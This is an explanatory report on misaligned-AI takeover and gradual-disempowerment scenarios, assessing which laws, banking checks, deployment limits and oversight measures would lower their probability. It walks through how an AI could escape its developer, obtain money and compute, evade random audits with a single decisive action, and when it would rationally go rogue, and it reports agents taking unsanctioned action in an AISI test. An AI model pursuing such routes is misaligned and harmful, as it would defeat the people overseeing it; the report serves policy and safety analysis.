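# Which misaligned-AI scenarios institutional, economic and deployment measures could affect

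## Three ways of losing control to AI, and the measures proposed against them

Loss of control to artificial intelligence is a family of scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Most research on preventing it examines how developers train and test these systems and how the systems work internally. Other proposals would change the conditions around the systems instead, through laws, banking rules, limits on where AI may operate, and people's decisions not to help them. The practical question for any such proposal, such as a law that forbids AI systems to approve large bank transfers, is which catastrophe it would make less likely.

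Whether a measure could help depends on what one means by catastrophe, and people use the term loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer on the odds that insiders give for "doom", notes that some people use the word to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A rule on bank transfers might greatly affect one of these outcomes but hardly affect another.

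A *misaligned* AI system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend and would not accept. A minor example is a customer-service bot that is rewarded for closing complaints and closes them without solving the customers' problems. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision. An agent asked to book a trip to Lisbon, for example, might compare fares, pay and enter the dates in a calendar. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organization, described companies starting to automate complex work with agents. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. Exam results are a proxy for learning, and a school under pressure can raise them without teaching its students more.

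A *threat model* is a causal account of how a harm would happen, specific enough to show where someone could stop it. "A burglar could climb on the bins and push open the bathroom window, because the latch is broken" is a threat model, since a householder can see from it what to repair, but "we might have a burglary" is too vague for that. A *sociotechnical measure* works through institutions, law, markets or conditions of deployment, rather than through a model's training or internals. Similarly, requiring a prescription for a medicine controls who can get it without changing the medicine itself.

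### The scenarios

In a **sudden takeover**, a single AI system or its coordinated copies seize decisive power before people can respond. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with raising the idea in informal posts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with developing it systematically. The argument rests on orthogonality, the thesis that any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal, and instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people, without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

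In a **gradual loss of control**, people lose influence step by step as many agents pursue measurable proxies, without any single act of seizure. The scenario comes from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set aside the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its makers. He suggested that machine learning would first make people much better at getting whatever they can measure. In one of his examples, laws become excellent at seeming to solve problems.

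The third scenario concerns the **AI-run organization**, a firm or public agency in which AI systems make most decisions and people have at most formal authority. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the best known, automated companies trade more and more with one another until their "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it.

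### How researchers sort the scenarios

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, classifies such scenarios by how the catastrophe comes about. A *decisive* existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An *accumulative* one builds up as smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

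The decisive path starts from one superintelligent system and spreads through nearly every part of society, since nearly every part has some connection to that system. Nothing offsets the system's growth, and each computer it acquires makes it better at acquiring the next. The accumulative path starts from many AI systems that each disrupt a different area, such as the labour market, the news or household devices, and these disruptions then worsen one another. To illustrate this path, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated video has wrecked public debate, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. A cyberattack on the power grids of three continents then makes the damage irreversible.

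Her accumulative category only partly overlaps with the two slow scenarios. Much of the damage in her story comes from people who misuse AI, such as criminals and governments that spy on their citizens. Her story also ends in a crash, which other accounts of slow decline do not require. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden jump in what AI can do. The difference matters to a regulator because hardened power grids would help a great deal in Kasirzadeh's 2040 but very little in a world where the grid works perfectly and no human has a say in running it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. If institutions decayed badly enough to disrupt the supply of chips or electricity,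 AI progress might stall, and so might the loss of human influence.

*Threat Model Literature Review* instead groups published accounts of AI risk by what goes wrong in training and by the path from there to catastrophe. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the literal terms of a badly written objective. In *goal misgeneralization*, it learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. The review judged each account by how well it helps researchers choose alignment projects, so it is less useful for drafting laws.

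One of the accounts it summarizes does lend itself to that purpose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and that understand the uses of power.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, and the latter still look attractive to deploy.
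4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very large effects.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six claims to get about 5% by 2070, which he would have raised by a couple of points to allow for scenarios that break his assumptions. Because he multiplied them, halving any one probability halves the total if the others stay the same. Alignment research mainly affects the probability of the third claim. A liability law could affect the second by making dangerous systems less profitable, and a limit on deployment could affect the fourth.

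Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* instead classifies the ways humanity might survive. It starts from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. On this approach, a measure helps if it makes one of the ways of surviving more likely.

### How likely researchers thought each one

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the scenarios, but its answers date from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance contacted, 75 replied. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios were a sudden takeover, the two described in Christiano's post, a war that AI made worse, deliberate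 misuse, and "other".

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". Individual estimates varied widely. For sudden takeover, the middle half ranged from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for sudden takeover since entering the field, though Clarke and colleagues note that this may only mean they had shifted some of the probability to other scenarios.

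The survey had no option for AI-run organizations because Critch's post appeared seven months after the questionnaire went out. Any probability respondents gave to that idea must have been counted under "other" or under similar scenarios. Clarke and colleagues described the results as signposts and worried, among other things, that the scenarios overlapped. The results support only the modest conclusion that in 2020 the specialists had no consensus that would have justified preparing for one scenario and neglecting the rest.

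*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports answers given in February 2026 by 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with no breakdown by scenario. When respondents chose the sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy, policy and governance work came at the top, while technical safety research came tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it. Critics replied under the post that the organizers had drawn their guests largely from one intellectual circle, and that widely read memos had promoted some of the winning priorities beforehand. The survey is decent evidence of where that circle now wants more resources to go, but weak evidence of what would work.

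### Four families of measures

The case for looking beyond the model is partly economic. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. He adds that alignment would not be enough even if it worked. If everyone woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, he argues, people would soon exploit flaws in today's laws and norms that only the limits of human minds keep them from exploiting now.

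The proposals fall into four groups. The first is to withhold human cooperation. An AI system without a body needs people to sign leases, ship parts, mix chemicals and follow orders, and those people can refuse. The second is to restrict deployment in critical systems, for instance by keeping AI out of military command or away from the controls of a power station. The third is to identify agents and control their money. An *agent identifier*, a credential that links an agent's actions to a responsible person or organization, would work alongside *know-your-customer checks*, the identity checks banks must make before serving a customer. The fourth is to make AI-run organizations legally accountable, so that a court can still summon someone and seize assets when no human really directs a company.

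All four measures have a drawback for whoever adopts them. Krueger gives the example of having a human approve each decision. An organization takes weeks to discuss a result that an automated process could act on in milliseconds, and a competitor may not wait.

### The claim under test

A common view, supported by a good argument, holds that such measures are weak against sudden takeover and central against the other two scenarios. Institutions restrain people by making particular courses of action unattractive or slow, but a system more capable than all its opponents needs only one course that remains open. Closing five of its six ways to obtain money, for example, would change little. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes Carlsmith as arguing that controlling the circumstances of deployment gets harder as capabilities grow, because greater capability opens more options, and that correcting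 a misaligned system after deployment seems to require power comparable to its own. Punishment also works only if somebody is still in a position to impose it.

In the slow scenarios, people gradually lose control as firms, agencies and governments make ordinary decisions to hand AI one more task. Each decision involves a contract, a budget, a licence or a bank account, all of which the law already covers. Nobody is searching for gaps in the rules, and there is time to notice that a rule has failed and write a better one.

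One group of critics thinks the claim underestimates what institutions could do against takeover. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* imagines a voluntary standard that requires companies to have strong evidence of security and alignment before deploying a model able to replicate itself. Companies could evade the standard, but fear of bad publicity and unhappy staff would push some of them to work harder on alignment. The same essay argues that security good enough to make stealing a model take months could matter, since a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. Kasirzadeh also wants strong institutions for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced development, strict protocols and coordinated emergency response, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of sector regulators who pool their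 data.

Nearly all of these examples take effect before a superior adversary exists, by influencing whether anyone builds it, steals it or releases it carelessly. The core of the claim still holds, since a bank's identity checks may do nothing once a vastly superior system has escaped human control, but "weak against takeover" is too broad a verdict on institutions in general. The argument about open routes also assumes that the system is superior. A system that still depends on human technicians and rented computers has fewer ways around a refusal.

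The opposite criticism is that institutions will fail in the slow cases as well. In Christiano's post, people cope for a while by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Then the repair work itself becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand it to a process that again optimizes for something easy to measure. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, the collective system is more powerful than they are and could stop them from taking the work back. On this view, slow failures run through institutions, which gives regulators many places to intervene but also means that the regulators themselves fail. The time for revising bad rules, which the claim counts as an advantage, would then be limited, and nobody knows when it would run out.

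In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic" mitigations. Of the three most relevant risks, the estimate fell furthest for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, from about 17% to 7%. It fell from about 17% to 9% for misalignment and from 18% to 11% for concentration of power. As a rough check, these estimates only partly fit the common view, under which one might expect the mitigations to do most for the structural risks and least for misalignment.

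The comparison is only weak evidence. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than losing control of the future. Each expert also had to imagine their own package of mitigations, which may well have included technical ones.

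## How to test whether a measure affects a scenario

The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned each devised and judged their own package of mitigations. A legislator decides on one law at a time, so she needs a way to test how a single measure would affect a single scenario. No standard method exists. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and reported that the field has no consensus on best practice. The European Union's Code of Practice nevertheless calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from the AI developers who sign it.

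Nuclear engineers have had a method since 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that split a reactor catastrophe into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them. It suits reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system, which may also look for ways around whatever people put in its path. A usable test therefore borrows the engineers' approach and adds questions about evasion:

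1. Write the scenario as a sequence of stages.
2. List the routes through each stage, meaning the different ways an AI system could complete it.
3. Mark the routes that the measure closes or narrows.
4. Name the people who must carry the measure out and what they would gain by evading it.
5. Ask whether the measure still holds when the AI system works to defeat it.
6. Decide whether it prevents the harm, delays it, detects it or allows repair.

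### Stages and routes

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a scenario as a sequence of events that starts with one trigger and ends in a concrete harm. The steps in between include human mistakes, technical failures, and safeguards that hold or fail. Each step should be specific enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened, as in "the AI rents 1,000 processors".

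Suppose a misaligned AI system tries to keep running where its developer cannot switch it off. It must copy itself out of the developer's data centre, obtain money and then rent computers. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, copying itself out works with probability 0.2. The system can earn money online through a bank account opened with forged papers, steal cryptocurrency, or persuade a sympathetic person to pay, and each of these three routes works with probability 0.5. The only route to computers is through a large cloud company, and it also works with probability 0.5.

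A stage succeeds if at least one of its routes does. When the routes are independent, the simplest calculation is to find the probability that all of them fail and subtract it from one:

P(stage) = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that a given route works, and ∏ means that one multiplies the terms for all the routes together. The money stage comes to 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875. The scenario needs every stage, so its probability is the product over the stages:

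P(scenario) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2) × … × P(stage n)

Suppose a legislature can pass one of two laws. The first makes banks check documents so thoroughly that forged papers stop working, which leaves two routes to money. The second makes cloud companies check their customers, which cuts the chance that the only route to computers works from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Law (all figures invented) | Escape | Money | Computers | Whole scenario |
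|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8.75% |
| Checks at banks | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Checks at cloud companies | 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.1 | 1.75% |

The cloud law lowers the risk by four-fifths and the banking law by only a seventh, even though only the banking law closes a route completely. The cloud law has more effect because every version of the scenario passes through the cloud company, whereas only one version in three needs the bank account. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends using risk models to find such bottlenecks and concentrating safeguards there.

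The product formula also helps funders decide what to spend on. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) multiplies the probabilities that a catastrophe starts, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. As with Carlsmith's six claims, halving any one of these halves the total, so the paper advises funders to ask which probability they could halve the most times. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. For example, closing two of the money stage's three routes would only lower its probability from 0.875 to 0.5, which is less than a halving.

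The analysis so far covers a single attempt. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, times the harm. Even with a good safeguard, risk can remain high if there are many attempts. If 50 systems made independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99% with no law and still about 59% with the cloud law.

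### Where independence fails

The stage formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently and that the AI system tries all of them. But if a failed attempt would expose it, a system that plans ahead can try only once, and it will choose the route most likely to succeed. In that case, if each of the three routes has a 0.5 chance of success, the banking law has no effect, because the probability of the money stage is 0.5 both before and after it.

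The formula can also understate the effect of closing a route. Suppose the forged papers work with probability 0.9 and the other two routes with probability 0.5 each. By the formula, closing the best route lowers the stage's probability of success from 0.975 to 0.75. If the system can try only one route and picks the best, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a much larger drop. An analyst therefore needs to know which route the system would choose, as well as how many there are.

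Independence also fails when one weakness opens several routes or defeats several safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection. The paper is about ways to train and design AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to laws. For example, a bank and a cloud company that consult the same identity database will both accept the same forgery.

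A hidden common cause can also link the stages. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong system passes each of two stages with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. The average for each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because a system that has passed the first stage is probably strong. Each probability in the product should therefore be conditional on success in the earlier stages. Jackson and colleagues discuss tracking these dependencies with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record which events depend on which, but add that experts find it difficult to supply well-calibrated versions of the numbers these networks need.

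### Evasion by people and by the AI system

A law works only if people carry it out, and doing so may leave them worse off. Dung and Mai use the term *safety tax* for what developers give up to make a system safe, often performance. A higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to proceed unsafely. Their extreme case is a proposal to build only AI systems like those that existed in 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but too many developers would gain from breaking the rule.

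In the invented example, the cloud company pays the tax, because checks cost it money and drive some customers to rivals. If companies with a fifth of the market skipped the checks and the AI system picked a supplier at random, its chance of renting computers would rise from 0.1 to 0.18. If the system knew which companies skipped them, it would choose one of those, and its chance would be 0.5, the same as with no checks at all. So with four-fifths compliance, the measure can keep most of its effect or lose all of it, depending on whether the AI system can identify the companies that don't comply.

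Ordinary risk assessment is of little use for an adversary of this kind. Jackson and colleagues point out that the main frameworks for cybersecurity risk assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities. A measure that passes the fifth step today may fail it after the next model release, so the answer needs a date and a description of the system the analyst had in mind.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith describes several ways oversight can fail. Reviewers may be too expensive to check more than a sample of actions, or too slow to prevent damage. An AI system that reviews another may deliberately approve bad actions. If reviewers check a random 10% of actions, the chance that they check none of the harmful ones is about 0.5% for a plan that needs 50 and 73% for a plan that needs three. Random audits could therefore work well against a long campaign of small frauds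 but badly against one decisive transfer.

Carlsmith's main worry is that advanced systems might find strategies that people could neither think of in advance nor recognize in progress. The list of routes would omit such strategies. It therefore needs an entry for routes nobody has thought of, and a high enough probability for that entry changes the result. Suppose the cloud example had a hidden second route to computers that worked with probability 0.5. The law would then reduce the probability of that stage from 0.75 to 0.55, a cut of about a quarter instead of four-fifths.

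### How an imperfect barrier can deter

So far we have assumed that the AI system always makes the attempt, but Carlsmith asks when it would have reason to. He simplifies the decision to a comparison between the system's best plan for gaining or keeping power in ways people did not intend (its best rogue option) and continuing to cooperate (its best non-rogue option). The value of the rogue option depends on how likely it is to succeed, what success brings, what the system must do along the way and what happens if it fails. He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system to steal money. Even if she would probably get away with it, she might decide against it because her salary is good, she thinks theft is wrong or she fears prison.

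Suppose an AI system values a successful attempt at 100 points, a failed attempt at −50 and cooperation at 20 (these numbers are invented). If an attempt has a 60% chance of success, its expected value is (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × −50) = 40, which is more than the value of cooperation, so the system tries. If a measure lowers the chance to 40%, the expected value falls to 10, which is less than the value of cooperation, so the system does not try. The measure has removed the risk in this case, but someone who looked only at the probability of success would conclude that it had cut the risk by a third.

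The result depends heavily on the consequences of failure. If nobody noticed failed attempts, the system could fail and still collect its 20 points for apparent cooperation. An attempt with a 40% chance of success would then be worth 52 points, and the system would go ahead. An alarm that blocks nothing can make an imperfect barrier much more effective. A measure could also close the covert routes and leave only those that involve something like violence, which the system's training may have made it unwilling to use. Other proposals would raise the value of cooperating by rewarding it.

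Carlsmith calls this *option control*, which changes what an AI system can do or gain, as opposed to what it wants. He thinks it is most promising for systems short of superintelligence. If a system is nearly certain to succeed, the penalty for failure hardly affects its decision. If it also has many routes to success, it can probably find one that it has no aversion to. The comparison also assumes that the system plans, cares about results far enough ahead and judges its chances reasonably well. A system that overestimates its own abilities might attempt something hopeless.

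### Prevention, delay, detection and repair

The sixth step asks where in the chain of events a measure acts. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, supply a framework for this. Their chain runs from the development of an AI capability through its spread to its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Limits on what developers build or release act on the first two links. The framework is about the other three, and it takes as given which AI systems exist and who has them:

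- *Avoidance* makes a harmful use less likely, by making it more difficult or more costly.
- *Defence* accepts that the use will occur and reduces the initial harm.
- *Remedy* accepts the initial harm and reduces what follows from it.

They illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train staff to recognize such emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that whatever the criminal steals and sells is less useful (remedy). A prison sentence counts as avoidance, even though a court imposes it after the crime, because it mainly works by deterring people beforehand.

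Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. In this scenario, the "use" stage is institutions' growing reliance on AI, and the initial harm occurs when AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. Avoidance would limit automation in certain industries or government roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials for new medicines. Defence would include human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, they suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, on the model of antitrust enforcement. They offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any would work. The remedy depends on an agency that can still enforce its orders, so an analyst should check whether earlier stages of the scenario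 would have disabled the agency.

Measures that detect or delay a problem need a further check, because neither detection nor delay stops anything unless people respond in the time available. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release powerful models in stages, to give society time to identify the risks, choose responses, put them into practice and measure the results. This process can be slow, and they note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Delaying a release by six months would not help much if the reform needed takes ten years.

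### When a measure changes a rate

A gradual loss of control may include no attempt that a measure could block and no stage that anyone could call a success. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their step-by-step method suits diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. For these risks, it makes more sense to ask how fast people are losing influence and whether a measure would slow the loss.

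A simple model follows the share of important decisions that people make. If the share H shrinks at a continuous rate r, then after t years

H(t) = H(0) × e^(−rt)

and the share halves every ln 2 ÷ r years, or about 0.69 ÷ r. At an invented rate of 20% a year, it halves in about 3.5 years. A measure that brought the rate down to 10% would stretch this to about 7.

Suppose people start with 80% of the decisions and can no longer take any back once their share reaches 20%. Their share must halve twice to get there, which takes about 7 years at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. The measure gives them seven more years, but if they do nothing with those years, their share still falls to 20%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that slowing the spread of a catastrophe works if something else can eventually stop or reverse the damage.

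The model can also include repair, in which people reclaim, at a continuous rate g, the decisions that AI systems hold. The human share then settles at g ÷ (g + r) instead of falling towards zero. With g at 5%, it settles at 20% when r is 20%, which is the point of no return, and at about 33% when r is 10%, which leaves some margin. In this example, slowing the loss alone only delays reaching the point of no return, and repair alone leaves the human share at that point, but doing both keeps the share above it.

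The model is crude. The rate may rise as each handover makes the next one easier, so a halving time based on past data may be too optimistic. The share is also hard to measure. An official could count the decisions that carry a human signature, but a manager who signs without reading has already handed over the decision. The model is still useful for sorting proposals. A rule requiring human approval might lower r, and a power to cancel AI contracts might raise g. Requiring firms to keep trained staff would change neither, but it might lower the point at which people can no longer take back control.

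### Common mistakes

Advocates often credit a measure with securing a stage even though substitutes for that stage remain open. For example, a banking regulator might announce that banks had turned away 10,000 suspicious applications, but the applicants may have gone on to steal cryptocurrency instead. The number of applicants who obtained money by any means would be a better figure. If the substitutes are slower or easier to notice, the measure deserves some credit, which the analyst should record as credit for delay or detection.

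A measure can reduce risk without stopping every attempt, but sceptics tend to dismiss measures that are imperfect. The hypothetical cloud law let one attempt in ten through and still cut the risk to a fifth. Carlsmith likewise argues that making it harder for an AI system to succeed in going rogue can matter even when some rogue options stay open. When a critic finds a way around a measure, the next question is how likely the system would be to take that route and succeed.

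## Sudden takeover: what a single AI system would need

In the invented example of the two laws, the AI system ends up running where its developer cannot switch it off. To take over, that system or its coordinated copies would also have to leave people unable to stop them, and then keep running for as long as their goals required. A takeover therefore has five stages, each of which depends on something in the outside world.

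| Stage | What it requires from outside | Routes, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Escape, or capture of its own oversight | Weak security, or reviewers who miss bad actions | Copying itself out; corrupting the monitoring from inside; release by people |
| Computing power | Chips, data centres, electricity | The developer's own machines; rented or stolen ones |
| Money and access | Accounts, passwords, people who act for it | Earning, stealing, persuading |
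| Disabling opposition | Control over something people need or fear | Force, sabotage, political control behind a human front |
| Survival afterwards | Power, repairs, spare parts, new chips | Human workers, robots, existing stocks |

A system might skip some of these stages. If it stayed in its developer's data centre and corrupted the monitoring there, it would already have computing power, so identity checks at cloud companies would have no effect on it.

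### Escape: evidence from simulated networks

Researchers have measured the escape stage better than the others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours.

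AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. British and American government evaluators later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on the same range, and TechInformed reports that it finished one attempt in ten. Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable machines can run it. A model released this way can run outside its developer's control without having to escape, and the developer cannot recall it.

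AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had solved it.

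| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The test conditions favoured the models. On The Last Ones, they started with network access and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On Zero Energy, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error also started them further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security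 Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organization or evade a capable security team, but he also noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

Irregular's outside assessment from September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, similarly found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. A system that can break through defences but cannot hide may still fail to take over.

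All these models were doing a task that evaluators had set, so the results are evidence of ability, not of a tendency to escape. There is less evidence about tendencies. In July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The incident shows that agents can go beyond their assigned task when their environment allows it, but it was far from an attempt to seize power.

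Developers can no longer expect a network without active monitoring to offer much protection against the best models. The tests provide very little evidence about the other four stages, because a model that takes over a simulated company still has no army, power station or chip factory.

### Disabling opposition

Accounts of takeover differ most over how the system would overcome resistance. In some, it strikes everywhere at once with technology people have never seen. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a slower takeover in a world where neither vast superintelligence nor microscopic self-copying machines are possible. The system first gains power in one country, with human helpers and a human figurehead. It then has robots build more robots there until it no longer needs people, which might take about a year by the post's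 rough guess. It attacks the rest of the world only after that.

This version gives other countries a chance to stop the AI. It would struggle to capture many governments at once, because different political systems call for different methods. It would also be highly vulnerable while building its robot economy, which would be hard to hide and which foreign governments could attack before it was finished. But somebody would have to notice in time and be willing to act against what looks like a normal, if secretive, state.

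In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined three ways AI might help end humanity: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious tampering with the climate. According to The Sociable's summary, AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if it were programmed to do so and had enough access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* adds that the researchers thought extinction possible but extremely difficult, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

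People can withhold two of those conditions, access and authority, which is why some proposals would keep AI away from weapons and power grids. The network tests suggest that withholding access may not be enough, since a capable system might take it anyway. Authority is harder to steal where a decision needs several people to act in person.

Extinction would also be much harder for an AI system to bring about than takeover. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. Someone could agree with him about extinction and still worry about losing control, because a system could govern people without killing them all.

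### What people do for AI systems today

A system that had defeated all opposition would still need electricity, working machines and eventually new ones. People currently do nearly all the work of supplying these. They run power stations, make and install replacement parts, mine the quartz that becomes silicon, turn the silicon into chips, and transport materials between stages. AI systems would reach *self-sufficiency* when they could maintain and expand their hardware, power and supply chains without human labour.

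The research group AI Impacts argues that a system that killed everyone before that point would probably doom itself too. The group is responding to a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2022, in which losing to a powerful AI is at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The power grid would then fail for lack of staff. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI systems last about five to seven years, by the group's figures, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. A few companies dominate each step, the steps are spread around the world, and engineers pass much of the expertise to each other without writing it down.

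AI Impacts considers several ways around this problem. A very capable system might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but unless it had practised, its future would depend on untested skills. If it did practise, people would have a good chance of noticing, since it is much easier to spot an AI system making semiconductors than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. It could instead force or persuade the skilled workers to carry on, though it would need many of them in many countries.

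The argument assumes a system with long-term goals, which give it a reason to survive. AI Impacts accepts that a system without such goals might destroy both people and itself, as some human murderers do. A system that misjudged its own abilities could do the same. One reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's position and so overlooks obvious partial solutions.

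Even if the argument is right, an AI system's dependence on human workers would do more to protect people's lives than to keep them in control. A system that needed engineers and electricians could seize power and keep them at work. But it would have a strong reason not to alienate them, since a strike at power stations could stop its computers within hours. People would therefore have bargaining power for as long as the system depended on them, provided enough of them knew what was happening and could act together.

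### How long the dependence might last

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ by decades over when AI will stop depending on humans. Their test is whether AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, thinks they will more likely than not reach that point within 10 years. Lee, who writes about technology at *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

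Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he saw small robots delivering lunches to university students and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough, yet they are still uncommon. Humanoid robots face harder problems. Human hands have dense touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless to most businesses. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable humanoid robots.

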